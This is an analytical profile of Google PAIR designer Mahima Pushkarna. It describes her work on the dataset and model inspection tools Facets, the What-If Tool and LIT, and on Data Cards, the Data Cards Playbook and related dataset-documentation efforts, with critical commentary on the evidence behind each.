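# Mahima Pushkarna: a designer's work at Google's People + AI Research team

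## Design training and first tools at Google, 2006 to 2020

Mahima Pushkarna is an information designer who joined Google around 2017. She makes tools and documents that help people understand machine learning data and models. She is best known as first author of *Data Cards* (2022), a paper with Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson that proposed a format for documenting datasets. Data Cards grew out of her earlier work designing software for inspecting data and models.

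A dataset is a collection of examples that people use to train or test a machine-learning model, a program that makes predictions from patterns in those examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers often practise on a set of US census records from the University of California, Irvine, in which each row describes one person. Columns called features hold facts such as age, education and marital status, and another column, the label, records whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model trained on these rows can take a new person's details and return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely that person is to earn more than $50,000. If the rows contain a mistake or include very few people from some group, the predictions may be less accurate, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

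Pushkarna's team, People + AI Research (PAIR), is a group of researchers, engineers and designers at Google that studies how people and AI systems work together and builds tools for that purpose. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who work on data visualisation, founded it with Jess Holbrook, a user-experience researcher. Google PAIR's *We are Designers* argues that machine learning should involve the communities it affects. Viégas gave an example of bias in an interview, Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*. An app that recommends ten well-rated cafés nearby is accurate by the usual measure, she said, but it may have left out every small, locally owned one. PAIR builds visualisations that make such a bias easy to spot.

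A designer on a team like this decides what the software shows and what users can do with it, then watches people try it and changes what confuses them. Pushkarna's Google Research staff profile lists interface design, visual design, strategy and design research among her tasks.

### Training and early jobs

Most public information about her life before Google comes from a CV she wrote herself, which is on her page on Coroflot, a portfolio site for designers. Her Google profile names the same schools but gives no dates, and she wrote that too, so it doesn't independently confirm the CV.

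By this account, she studied visual communication design at the Srishti School of Art, Design and Technology in Bangalore from 2006 to 2010, with a term at the University of Michigan's art school in early 2009. She freelanced from 2007 to 2013. During that time she also spent six months as art director at a Bangalore advertising agency and a little over a year as design manager for a retail business, the KMB Group. The work was commercial and covered websites, packaging, shop displays and brand identities. Some of it involved testing websites on users.

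In 2014 she moved to Boston for a master's degree in information design and visualisation at Northeastern University. In *Mahima Pushkarna is making data easier to understand*, an interview on Google's company blog (Klimenko, 2022), she said she had seen the power of visualising data early in her career but found spreadsheets intimidating, and wondered whether design could make complexity easier to communicate. For the second half of 2015 she worked at Innovation By Design, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where her team, which included researchers from MIT's Mobile Experience Lab, planned future products for a consumer-electronics company. She was also working with the lab on her master's thesis.

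The CV stops there. A later speaker biography from World IA Day, an annual event for information architects, also lists a job designing visualisation tools at Ion Interactive, a marketing-software company. The biography gives no dates, but she probably held the job between the end of 2015 and her move to Google.

### Arrival at Google

According to Klimenko's interview, published on 30 June 2022, Pushkarna joined Google "five years ago". Facets, a tool for looking at datasets, launched on 17 July 2017, and Wexler's announcement, *Facets* (2017), names her as one of three people who made it. She was therefore working at Google by then, and very likely some months earlier, since the software was already finished.

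She told Klimenko that she was the first full-time visual designer at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups, and that she had no background in machine learning when she joined. Speaker biographies from the following years list her as a member of Big Picture, the data-visualisation group that Viégas and Wattenberg led.

Pushkarna thinks that engineers surrounded by colleagues with the same expertise can easily come to assume that everyone experiences their technology as they do. In fact, experiences vary a great deal between users and settings, and she sees it as a designer's job to keep that in view. She said she does this by asking her colleagues simple questions at the very start of a project. How are people using the tool, and what are they learning from it? Who else might be involved? Do they have the skills that the team assumes they have? This is her own account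 of her job, published on her employer's blog, but the last question did turn out to have an awkward answer for one of the tools she worked on.

### Facets

Facets consists of two displays. Facets Overview draws a small chart for every feature in a dataset, showing how its values are distributed and how many are missing or zero. It can list the most lopsided features first and overlay two datasets, typically a model's training and test data.

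Wexler's demonstration with the census records revealed an error that few people would find by reading rows. The label for lower earners was "<=50K" in the training data but "<=50K.", with a full stop, in the test data. A computer would treat these as different labels, so anyone who trained a model on the first file and tested it on the second would have got a meaningless result. The same display also shows skews in the data. About 90% of people in the census data have capital gains of exactly zero, while a few have gains of up to $100,000.

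The other display, Facets Dive, shows every example at once, as a dot or a thumbnail, and lets the user sort the examples into rows and columns by any feature. The team tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, sorting them into rows by label and columns by a model's prediction. One cell held the photographs labelled as cats that the model had classified as frogs. One of them actually showed a frog, so the label was wrong, but the model's correct prediction would have been counted as an error in its overall accuracy.

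The announcement describes Facets as a collaboration between Pushkarna, James Wexler and Jimbo Wilson, without specifying what each of them did. PAIR has since archived the code, so it is still public but read-only. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to May 2023.

### The What-If Tool

The What-If Tool, which Google launched in September 2018, let users change an example and see what a model would do with it, without any programming. Facets could display a model's predictions but could not do this. In the launch post, *The What-If Tool*, Wexler (2018) credited "UX design by Mahima Pushkarna" (UX is user experience). This is the most specific credit for her work from these years. She is also the second of six authors on the research paper that followed, *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019).

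The software feeds examples to a model and collects the scores, without needing access to the model's internals. A user supplies a trained model and some data, and can then open any example and edit it. An ordinary laptop can handle about 100,000 rows like those in the census set, or some 2,000 small images. Wexler and colleagues picked a person with capital gains of $3,411, to whom a neural network had given a score of 0.336. This was below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the model classed the person as a low earner. When they changed the capital gains to $20,000 and ran the model again, the score rose to 0.991.

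The tool can also search for the most similar person about whom the model predicted the opposite. The paper calls this person a counterfactual. To measure similarity, the tool compares two people feature by feature:

- For a number such as age, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by that feature's standard deviation, so that years and dollars become comparable.
- For a category such as occupation, the distance is zero if the two match. If they do not, it is the probability that any two people in the dataset would match on that feature.

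By default, the tool adds these distances up. For the person above, the nearest predicted high earner was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. That looks strange, since raising the capital gains had also turned the prediction positive. Another chart, which plots the score against every level of capital gains, explained this. The network associated small gains with low income and large gains with high income, while a zero, which most people have, was not necessarily a sign of either. A simpler linear model just gave higher scores for higher gains, and a user who had made only the one edit would have concluded that the neural network did the same.

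A separate tab deals with fairness, and it works by moving the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, both models put a much larger share of men than of women in the high-earning class, as do the true labels. The user can ask for "demographic parity", which requires the same share of each group to receive the positive prediction. In symbols, the tool looks for two cut-offs, *t*(men) and *t*(women), such that

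P(score ≥ *t*(men), among men) = P(score ≥ *t*(women), among women).

On the census data, this means raising the cut-off for men and lowering it for women. Other settings apply other definitions of fairness, such as equal accuracy in each group, and the error rates on screen change with each choice. The appropriate definition depends on the case, and the tool does not help users choose one. Wexler called its fairness measures a "useful quantitative starting point".

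#### Testing it on users

The design developed over 15 months of studies. Four teams and eight individuals at Google tried an early version on their own models while thinking aloud, then used it in their daily work for two to three weeks before an interview. After the release, five beginners attended a workshop, and more than 70 people attended another at Harvard.

The team had hoped to serve data journalists, activists and civil-society groups. Testing showed that people without a trained model and a dataset could do little with the tool, so the team narrowed its audience to those with some experience of machine learning. It openly acknowledged this change in its paper.

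In the early fairness view, moving a cut-off made all the dots on the screen rearrange at once. Users found the constant movement confusing and the delay irritating, although designers usually consider such tight linking a virtue. The team replaced the dots with plain tables of errors and a curve.

#### What people found with it

One researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples and a model already in use, and noticed that changing one feature, which should have mattered a good deal, never changed the prediction. A previously unnoticed bug had been keeping the feature from reaching the model.

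The most ambitious use was by MIT students who wanted to know whether the Boston police stopped and frisked people fairly. They trained a linear model to imitate officers' decisions to search or frisk, using records from a police dataset of more than 150,000 encounters between 2011 and 2015. Then they looked for counterfactuals, the most similar encounters for which the model predicted the opposite decision. Many differed only in the date, time and officer involved. The students found that age, gender and race mattered, as they had expected, but concluded that the officer's identity mattered most.

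The paper does not discuss how the rule for categories skews this search. A mismatch on a feature with many possible values, such as the officer, adds very little distance, because two randomly chosen stops will rarely share an officer. A mismatch on gender adds far more. The search will therefore tend to find pairs that differ only in the officer, whatever the relative importance of the features. These pairs show that the model's output depended on the officer, but they are weak evidence that the officer mattered more than race. The model is also only a simple imitation of the police's decisions, and it may have left out much of what officers responded to.

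The case for the What-If Tool rests on examples its makers chose, with no comparison to people doing the same job without it. This hardly matters for bugs, which either exist or don't, but it matters more for the claim that probing hypotheticals is a particularly powerful way to understand a model.

The tool began as part of TensorBoard, a dashboard for people who train models with Google's TensorFlow software, and moved to its own code repository in December 2019. Its latest numbered release was in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, which tracks open-source projects. Unlike Facets, it has not been archived.

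### Talks in 2019

Once both tools were in use, Pushkarna began to appear at design conferences. The Boston Calendar's *World IA Day Boston 2019* lists her among the speakers giving "lightning talks" at an event themed "Design for Difference". She also spoke that year at the Boston conference of the User Experience Professionals Association (UXPA). Neither event's listing gives the title of her talk. According to her UXPA Boston biography, *Mahima Pushkarna*, she occasionally taught at Northeastern and studied the impact of AI on design, and companies including Disney and GoPro had used her tools.

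### The Language Interpretability Tool

The What-If Tool suited models that sort or score things. In 2020, PAIR and Google's language researchers released the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) to address further questions about models that process language, such as which words in a sentence drove a prediction. Wexler and Tenney (2020) wrote in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* that it built on lessons from the What-If Tool.

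The accompanying paper, *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020), shows how an investigation might go. The team tested whether a model that judges film reviews as positive or negative could handle negation. They searched the test data for the word "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the model had judged correctly. Because a perfect score could have more than one explanation, they examined one of the sentences, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the model had correctly called negative.

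LIT can colour each word by its estimated influence on the prediction, producing a salience map. Here the map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Such maps are only estimates, so the team checked this one by editing the sentence. Without "not", the prediction became strongly positive. With "worst" in place of "ultimate", it became mildly positive, as it should for a film that is "not the worst". The design is useful because a user can go from a statistic to a single sentence to an experiment on that sentence without leaving the page.

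The team found a gender gap in a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence mentions a worker by occupation, such as a technician, and one other person, such as a customer. The team selected occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, and looked at the sentences where the pronoun referred to the worker. The model got 83% of these right when the pronoun was male and 37.5% when it was female.

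In another example, they traced a clumsy phrase in a machine-written news summary, about a cricket captain replaced "by former captain", to training articles full of the words "captain" and "former". This explanation is more speculative, because the tool retrieved those articles for their resemblance to the phrase and nobody retrained the model without them to see whether the error went away.

Tenney and colleagues write that LIT could handle only about 10,000 examples at once, and that it was for evaluating finished models, so it was no use for monitoring a model during training.

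Pushkarna's contribution to LIT is unclear. She is one of eleven authors, and the names after the two lead authors are listed alphabetically, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed. The launch post lists her as a contributor but doesn't describe her work.

LIT has outlasted related tools and taken on some of their features. According to Google PAIR's *Releases*, the developers added fairness cut-offs like those of the What-If Tool, and then a display modelled on Facets Dive. In December 2022 they renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool because it also worked on images and tables. Later versions cover models that write text, and Google recommends it to developers who use Gemma, its family of openly available language models.

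The example in that guidance is an assistant that advises people on restaurant dishes. It told someone who cannot eat eggs that a quiche was worth trying. LIT's colouring pointed to a sample answer in the developer's own instructions, which noted that a diner disliked onions and then recommended the onion soup. After the developer corrected the sample and added some general principles, the assistant advised against the quiche. Google credits the principles, but the developer made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated. Other people seem to have done this newer work. The 2024 paper on the colouring method for such models does not list Pushkarna among its six authors.

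## Designing Data Cards with Zaldivar and Kjartansson, to 2022

Facets could show that a dataset included very few people from some group, but not why. The reason was usually choices people had made while collecting and labelling the data, and often nobody had written those down. Pushkarna told Klimenko that she noticed this gap while working on Facets, when she began to think about fairness in data with her colleagues Andrew Zaldivar and Tulsee Doshi.

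Her example is age, which the makers of a dataset can record in two or three broad bands or in ten narrow ones. Models trained on the two versions will give very different results. If the only bands are "under 40" and "40 and over", a model cannot distinguish a 45-year-old from an 85-year-old, and nobody can check whether it works worse for the oldest people. Anyone who opens the file can see the bands, but not who chose them or why.

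She also thinks this kind of knowledge is fragile. The number of people involved in a dataset's life surprised her, and she said that context easily gets lost between them, even within one team, over time and as it passes through documents and emails.

### Datasheets and Model Cards

Two proposals from 2018 had already dealt with parts of the problem. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset is a list of questions for its makers, arranged by stage of work from motivation to maintenance. The questions include how much crowdworkers earned and whether the people in the data consented. The makers are meant to read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. Gebru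 and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they wanted the makers to reflect on their work.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed documenting each trained model with a Model Card, one or two pages on its intended uses and measured performance. The card would give separate scores for different groups of people and for combinations of characteristics such as age and gender. They meant it to complement datasheets.

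Data Cards cover much of the same ground as datasheets and differ mainly in being designed more around the reader. A Data Card is a set of short summaries, laid out so that people with different expertise can find what they need. It also comes with methods for writing new questions when a dataset doesn't fit the template. In *Data Cards*, a short paper for a 2021 NeurIPS workshop on data-centric AI, Pushkarna and Zaldivar contrasted this with the "prescriptive" approach of datasheets and Model Cards. That was a little unfair, since Gebru and colleagues had said their questions were not prescriptive and they expected teams to modify them. In the full paper of 2022, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson complained only that people had adopted the earlier formats prescriptively.

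### The collaborators

Zaldivar was listed third among the nine authors on the Model Cards paper. According to his Google Research profile, he has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and used machine learning to fight abuse of Google's products before he became a developer advocate promoting tools for building AI responsibly. The 2021 paper credits him and Pushkarna with equal contributions.

Doshi took part in the early discussions and is thanked in both papers, but she is not an author of either. She was head of product for Responsible AI at Google for five years and now leads product work on the company's Gemini model, according to her Google biography.

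Oddur Kjartansson had experience making datasets. The publications on his Google Research page are mostly about free recordings of speech in languages that have few of them, such as a Yoruba collection with more than four hours of speech from 36 volunteers. With seven others, he also wrote *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020), presented in March 2021. They argue that datasets resemble other infrastructure, which people take for granted until it breaks, and that their makers should document them as carefully as engineers document software. They proposed five documents for each dataset: a statement of requirements, a design document, a diary of the work, a testing report and a maintenance plan. A Data Card gathers scattered material of this kind into one place.

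Kjartansson joined Pushkarna and Zaldivar as third author on the full paper, *Data Cards*, which they presented in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

### Two years of trials

The format took 24 months to develop. The authors worked with 12 teams at Google to write 22 cards for datasets of images, text, tables, video and audio, and changed the design as problems came up. They also ran several studies.

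Nine people from outside Google, in fields including policy, law and academia, joined a focus group and marked up printed drafts. Participants across the studies complained that documents meant to provide transparency were opaque because they were dense and technical and assumed too much knowledge. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson came to define transparency as a plain-language explanation of what something is, what it does and why.

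A survey of 191 Google staff measured the relative importance of the topics in the template. It used the MaxDiff method, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists. The answers varied with a person's job and the type of data, but the authors did not publish the ranking.

Thirty experts from 16 Google teams then spent three days discussing what they needed from such documents. They could not name one example of excellent documentation but quickly offered plenty of terrible ones. The authors concluded that people needed explicit criteria for judging a card.

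Except for the focus group, these participants were all the authors' colleagues. The studies are good evidence of what people at one very large company wanted, but a small laboratory or a public agency might have other needs and much less time.

### How a card works

Pushkarna and colleagues divide the people around a dataset into three groups. Producers make the dataset and its documentation. Agents read the card to decide whether and how they or others should use the data. Users are people who use a product that relies on a model trained on the data. Producers tended to imagine every reader as an expert much like themselves, but few agents fitted that description, and some, such as ethics reviewers, might never open the dataset.

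At first, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson had a broad audience of experts and non-experts in mind. Testing narrowed that audience, as it did with the What-If Tool, and they now recommend Data Cards for agents who have technical expertise or can call on someone who does. They think users need different explanations, built into the product itself.

The smallest part of a card is a block, which has a title, a question and a space for the answer, sometimes with ready-made options. Blocks on one topic form a row, and stacked rows form a section. Detail increases from left to right, so a reader in a hurry can read down the left side while a specialist reads across. In finished cards, producers usually remove the questions and keep the titles and answers.

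The template covers 31 themes. Many are predictable, such as funding, access, original sources, labelling methods and known biases. Others are easier to forget, including information the producers collected but left out, and the specialist knowledge needed to use the data properly. The authors do not expect every theme to suit every dataset.

To write the questions for a theme, a team works at three levels of detail. The paper's example is sensitive information about people:

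- A "telescope" gives the overview. Does the dataset contain sensitive human attributes? The producer ticks the ones that apply, such as race, gender, age or religion. These ticks can serve as search tags in a large collection of cards, and they determine which further questions the producer needs to answer.
- A "periscope" asks for specifics. For each attribute ticked, did the team collect it on purpose, or did it merely leave enough in the data for someone to infer it?
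- A "microscope" asks about reasons. Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might that affect its use?

For Pushkarna's age bands, a telescope question would be whether the dataset records age, a periscope question would be what the bands are and how many people are in each, and a microscope question would be why there are only two. Telescope questions are easy to answer but not very useful alone. Producers found microscope questions hardest because they had to put implicit knowledge into words.

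Another method helps a team find questions it might have missed. It is called OFTEn, after the stages in a dataset's life, and the team takes one topic through all of them. Consent may look like a single yes-or-no matter, but it raises a different question at each stage:

| Stage | What it covers | Example question about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Purpose, planning and sources | Who set the terms of consent? |
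| Factuals | Counts and other facts that a computer can calculate | How many data points came with consent? |
| Transformations | Filtering, cleaning and labelling | What changes to the data do the terms allow? |
| Experience | Use in tests, research or products | Who may use the dataset, and for what? |
| n=1 | Individual examples | What does a data point with partial consent look like? |

The authors also use OFTEn in reverse, to check a finished card for gaps.

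### Grading the cards

Each new card initially went to two reviewers who knew the field but not the dataset. Their comments were often too vague for the producers to act on. The authors and a group of specialists therefore collected 98 concepts that people use to judge datasets and documentation, set aside 21 about usability and user experience, and sorted the rest into 20 clusters and then into five dimensions:

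- **Accountability:** whether the producers take responsibility for the dataset and explain their decisions.
- **Utility or use:** whether readers can tell if the dataset suits their task.
- **Quality:** whether the card conveys how rigorous and complete the dataset is, in terms that many readers can follow.
- **Impact or consequences of use:** what good or bad results readers should expect.
- **Risk and recommendations:** what could go wrong, and what the alternatives are.

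Reviewers grade each dimension from "poor" to "outstanding", give evidence for the grade and suggest a next step. One card described a dataset for evaluating a particular model. A reviewer graded the card "average" for utility because it explained how to get the dataset but not what the model did, an omission the producers could fix in a few sentences.

Several reviewers said they felt more confident with the new scheme, which is encouraging, though confident reviewers can still be wrong. The paper does not report how often two reviewers gave the same grade, or whether people made better decisions with highly graded cards.

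### Case study: people in photographs

The first case study concerns a part of Open Images, Google's public collection of about nine million photographs. Annotators had drawn boxes around objects in many of them, but only for labels that an image classifier had suggested and a person had confirmed. In most of the collection, they drew boxes only for the most specific of these labels. One photograph had the labels "person", "woman" and "suit", so the annotators boxed the woman and left out the men beside her. Software trained on such data to detect people may learn to overlook some of them.

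For *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), Schumann, Ricco and colleagues had annotators re-examine 100,000 of the images and draw a box around every person, which raised the number of boxes from 357,870 to 454,331. The annotators also recorded each person's apparent gender presentation and age range, which researchers can use to check whether a detector works equally well for different groups. Schumann and colleagues oppose using these labels to train software that guesses gender or age.

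Internal reviewers at Google recommended a Data Card so that readers could see what the dataset was and was not for. The producers reported on the card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable, and asked how annotators decided to use that label. The share turned out to be fairly typical for this kind of data. The team attributed it to the size of the boxes, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the photograph. The producers then added a section on box sizes to the card.

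The card, which Pushkarna and Zaldivar reprinted, partly supports this explanation. Of the boxes where annotators could judge neither age nor gender, 48.5% were that small, compared with 17.2% of those where they could judge both. But just over half of the boxes with neither label were larger, so size cannot be the only reason. The card also mentions people who are partly hidden.

Both Data Cards papers give the wrong size for this dataset, 100,000 boxes across 30,000 images. The card lists 454,331 boxes across 100,000 images. The papers' figures match only the newly added boxes, almost 100,000 across 30,474 images.

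The card probably contains an error too. It gives the share of "unknown" gender labels as 39.5%, the same as in the count by Schumann and colleagues. That count included gender labels for people marked as young, but the team changed all of those to "unknown" before releasing the data. The share in the released dataset should therefore be higher, possibly as high as 46%.

### Case study: biographies for testing translation

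The second dataset tests whether translation software gets people's gender right. Stella (2021), in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation*, explains that such software traditionally translated one sentence at a time, although a single sentence often doesn't reveal a person's gender. Spanish, for instance, often omits the pronoun, so software translating into English needs context from other sentences to choose between "he" and "she".

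Her team at Google had noticed that some models relied on names to work out gender, and that earlier training data had too few names from outside America. The team compiled 138 passages from Wikipedia (63 about women, 63 about men and 12 about rock bands or sports teams) and had professionals translate them into Spanish and German. Google later reported that models using context from surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors on this dataset than older models. This shows the dataset was useful, but it isn't evidence about the card.

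Reviewers recommended a card for this dataset too, and Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, names Pushkarna as the designer who worked on it with the translation team. This account is the most specific public record of her part in writing a card. The documentation took about 20 hours. Experts pointed out to the team that gender was hard to establish from the data, so the team agreed to label only "perceived" gender, based on words in the text such as "she" or "son". On the finished card, *Translated Wikipedia Biographies*, Austermann, Linch and colleagues also explain that the dataset has no non-binary people because the team could not find enough biographies to represent them accurately.

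According to Pushkarna and colleagues, the card forced the team to rethink design decisions, which lengthened the project but produced a "more principled and intentional dataset". They don't say how long the delay was, and the only change they identify is to the definition of gender. The team said that some discussions supposedly about the card were about the dataset, and would have been useful at the design stage.

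### Weaknesses and remedies

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson observed more than 18 producers and interviewed ten, and reported that many ignored the blank template and copied a finished card for a similar dataset. This saved time but carried over mistakes. Producers also deleted or reworded questions, which made the cards harder to compare. The grading scheme should catch some of the errors, and the three levels of question and OFTEn give teams a more orderly way to adapt a card. These measures don't prevent copying, and the authors say a better way to extend templates is still needed.

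The biographies card, as reprinted in the 2021 paper, appears to contain a copying mistake. Its 12 articles about bands and teams come from 12 countries, so each country should account for 8.33% of them, but Argentina and Brazil are listed at 1.59%, their figure in the neighbouring table about individuals. The sample entry is also marked as a German translation, but the text is Spanish. The authors recommend automating fields such as statistics, which would have prevented the wrong percentages. Readers objected strongly to automating fields that contain assumptions or reasons, much as Gebru and colleagues had objected to automating whole datasheets.

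Another bad habit was writing "N/A" when unsure of an answer. Readers cannot tell whether it means the question is irrelevant, the answer is secret or nobody knows. Participants in the studies said that known gaps mattered as much to their decisions as known facts. Pushkarna made the same point to Klimenko, and added that a team that notes what it doesn't know can narrow the gaps before collecting data. The authors want organisations to develop a richer vocabulary for uncertainty. Teams that wrote several cards began to do so on their own.

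Both case-study teams left the card until last, and it felt like a lot of extra work. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson suggest writing it alongside the dataset and giving each field to the person who knows most about it. This is sensible, but Gebru and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2018, so the advice alone is evidently not enough. Pushkarna and her co-authors also mention incentives, training and minimum requirements, which depend more on managers than on designers. Pushkarna told Klimenko she hoped Data Cards would become so ordinary that people would notice them only when they were missing.

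Some of the trouble came from using Google Docs for the templates. It made collaboration easy and kept a history of changes, but it limited answers to text, tables and images and ruled out the automation that producers kept asking for. The authors suggest web forms connected to the systems that hold the data.

The most serious gap is that Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson have no quantitative measure of whether Data Cards help. They write that defining one will require wide adoption across the industry and user studies at more companies, which means organisations would have to take up the format before anyone has measured its benefits. Researchers could run a modest experiment sooner. They could give two groups the same dataset, only one of them with a card, and count how many people in each group noticed that the dataset was unsuitable for some task.

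## The Data Cards Playbook and the uptake of Data Cards, 2021 to 2026

The Data Cards Playbook is a free toolkit of group activities and written guidance for working out who will read a Data Card, what those readers need to know and which colleagues have the answers. A blank template gives a team questions to answer but leaves this work to the team. Pushkarna and colleagues found in their workshops that teams usually arrived with a vague sense that transparency was a good thing, and had to agree on what they meant by it and whom it was for before they could choose any questions.

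The Playbook is older than the full paper on Data Cards. *Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas, 2021), the toolkit's page on GitHub, gives its publication date as 5 March 2021. That month Pushkarna, Zaldivar and their Google colleague Daniel Nanas presented it in a workshop at FAccT. According to FAccT's programme, small groups would each take a prepared scenario and identify the people who needed information about a dataset. They would then draft questions, assemble them into a rough template, look for gaps and plan how to get the answers.

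Google announced a fuller version on 17 November 2022. Pushkarna and Zaldivar (2022), in *The Data Cards Playbook*, wrote that 15 teams at Google had used their templates over the previous two years, and that the Playbook turned what had worked into repeatable steps. They counted 33 activities in four modules. By January 2026, Google Research's *Activities* listed 30:

| Module | What the team does | Activities | Example |
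|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Agrees on its aims and writes a template | 12 | Vote on the topics a card should cover, then discuss the disagreements |
| Inspect | Tests the template | 7 | Sort the questions into those that software can answer and those that need a person |
| Answer | Fills in the template | 6 | Draw a diagram of what could cause bad results when people use the dataset |
| Audit | Assesses the finished card | 5 | Compare the card with existing documents to see what it adds |

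Twenty of the 30 take less than an hour. Others, such as assembling the template, need several sessions.

### One activity from start to finish

The opening activity in Ask is for a team that has not yet discussed transparency. Its worksheet, Google Research's *A Transparency Primer*, is a set of slides with six prompts. The group spends five minutes on each, and a facilitator writes down three answers:

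1. Three words for the group's current experience of transparency in data
2. Three challenges to transparency in its present workflow
3. Three successful outcomes of transparency
4. Three failures of transparency
5. "In data, transparency is…"
6. "In data, transparency is not…"

After half an hour, the group uses a checklist to confirm that it has a definition of transparency, a shared understanding of what transparency is and is not, and a picture of success and failure. The checklist also includes knowing where in the group's workflow transparency comes about, although none of the prompts is directly about that.

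The worksheet also has no step for settling disagreements. If an engineer thinks transparency means publishing the code and a lawyer thinks it means explaining the risks in plain language, the group could put both answers on the slide and finish without noticing that it has two definitions. An experienced facilitator would probably notice, but the Playbook is meant for teams working on their own.

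Teams fill in the template later. Google Research's *User Guide* advises them to decide which questions are relevant, answer the multiple-choice ones, link to existing documents, add the easy facts and write the explanations last. It estimates that the writing takes a few hours, but warns that reviews and slow replies can prolong the work, and recommends leaving time for two or three extra analyses. Teams should then revisit a card about every six months.

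For the audit, two reviewers grade the card on the five dimensions from the Data Cards paper. Google Research's *Dimensions Rubric* allows five minutes for each. In that time, a reviewer can spot a vague or missing answer but can hardly check an answer against the data.

### Use inside Google

Pushkarna and Zaldivar describe two Google teams that used the activities. One was a data operations team, which prepared datasets for researchers. It made its own template and used it from the time a researcher requested a dataset until the team delivered it. The card recorded the steps of production, information from the outside firms that labelled the data, and approvals. The team managed the job through the card, which is the best answer so far to the complaint that a card feels like extra work at the end.

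The other team oversaw data for a health project. Its members interviewed the people who would rely on the documentation, then voted on possible topics to set aside the usual questions and find those specific to their data. They added the resulting questions to the records they already kept in their data repositories. The activities were apparently more useful to this team than the card format.

The announcement gives no figures for either team, such as time saved or mistakes caught. Pushkarna and colleagues noticed that Google staff who came across finished cards had begun to write their own without being told to. The Playbook's website mentions more than 40 Data and Model Cards at Google but doesn't give a separate count for each.

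### Healthsheet

*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022), a FAccT paper, adapted the datasheet of Gebru and colleagues for health data, which raises problems that a general template can easily miss. Pushkarna was the sixth of the paper's ten authors, all from Google. The paper adapted the datasheet rather than the Data Card, though the Playbook's GitHub page now offers templates for both.

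They drafted extra questions from the research literature, then interviewed 21 experts in fields including medicine, law, ethics and machine learning. The experts worried mainly about unclear descriptions of the data, subjective labels and the rules for which patients a study includes. One asked whether a dataset defined a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, since the choice can leave out women and ethnic minorities. The paper gives a similar example from multiple sclerosis, whose most common disability scale was originally defined for men in US Army hospitals during the Second World War.

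The finished Healthsheet has new questions on several such matters:

- **Versions:** Which version of the dataset does the document describe, and what changed from the last one?
- **Access:** Could people with disabilities take part? A tremor, for instance, can make a phone app hard to use.
- **Labels:** Who assigned them, by which definition, and what happened when the labellers disagreed? Acute kidney injury has more than one definition.
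- **Confounding:** Did the researchers record healthy patients on one device and sick patients on another? A model trained on such data could seem to detect the disease when it had only learned to recognise the device.

Interviewees disagreed most about the question on the research team's demographics. Most wanted to keep it. Four would have given priority to questions about the patients, the labels or the researchers' expertise, and two of these wanted to remove or change the demographic question. One objected that the team's make-up might explain why a dataset existed but did little to help interpret it. The authors kept the question and added another about the team's expertise.

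They then tried to complete the form for three public datasets: MIMIC-III, a large set of hospital records, and two on multiple sclerosis, MSOAC from clinical trials and Floodlight from a smartphone app. They had not made any of these, so they searched official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. Only MIMIC-III came with summary statistics, and even for that dataset they could not find out how some of the fields had been collected. They could only assume that the drug company Roche had paid for Floodlight.

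This is good evidence that outsiders struggle to find basic facts about health data. It is less certain whether a Healthsheet would help. All 21 interviewees said they would use one if it came with a dataset, but that is easy to say in an interview, and the study did not observe anyone choosing data with or without one. The paper adds that it examined only public datasets, although most health data is private, and that patients should have a say in future versions.

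The interviews also help explain why documentation is rare. Several participants weighed the effort against an uncertain reward, and one pointed out that researchers get more credit for publications than for sharing data. Another could imagine that the maker of a very peculiar dataset might not want to draw attention to its peculiarities. Rostamzadeh and colleagues noted that *Datasheets for Datasets* had 574 citations, but only a few of the people citing it had made a datasheet.

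### Adoption outside Google

Pushkarna told Klimenko that she wanted Data Cards to become a "cultural mainstay". She imagined people looking up why someone had made a dataset as easily as they look up a film's rating. She said the team had released the Playbook openly to lower the barrier.

In the Data Cards paper, she and her co-authors wrote that public and private organisations had since "sought to adopt similar constructs". They cited three: GEM, a benchmark for software that generates text; Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets; and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the US defence department's AI office. GEM is the only one of the three for which there is clear evidence that people used the Playbook.

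In *GEMv2*, Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) report that they judged GEM's old template on the five dimensions and found, among other faults, that nobody was clearly responsible for updating a card and that there was no process for checking its quality. They rewrote the template with telescope, periscope and microscope questions, which the finished cards show in three columns. An online form tracks the writer's progress and selects questions based on earlier answers. Every dataset in GEM must have a card, and the new version of the benchmark had 40 datasets.

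GEM convincingly demonstrates that the methods work on datasets from many institutions. But it is not independent adoption, because Pushkarna co-wrote the paper, as did Vivian Tsai, who worked on the Playbook.

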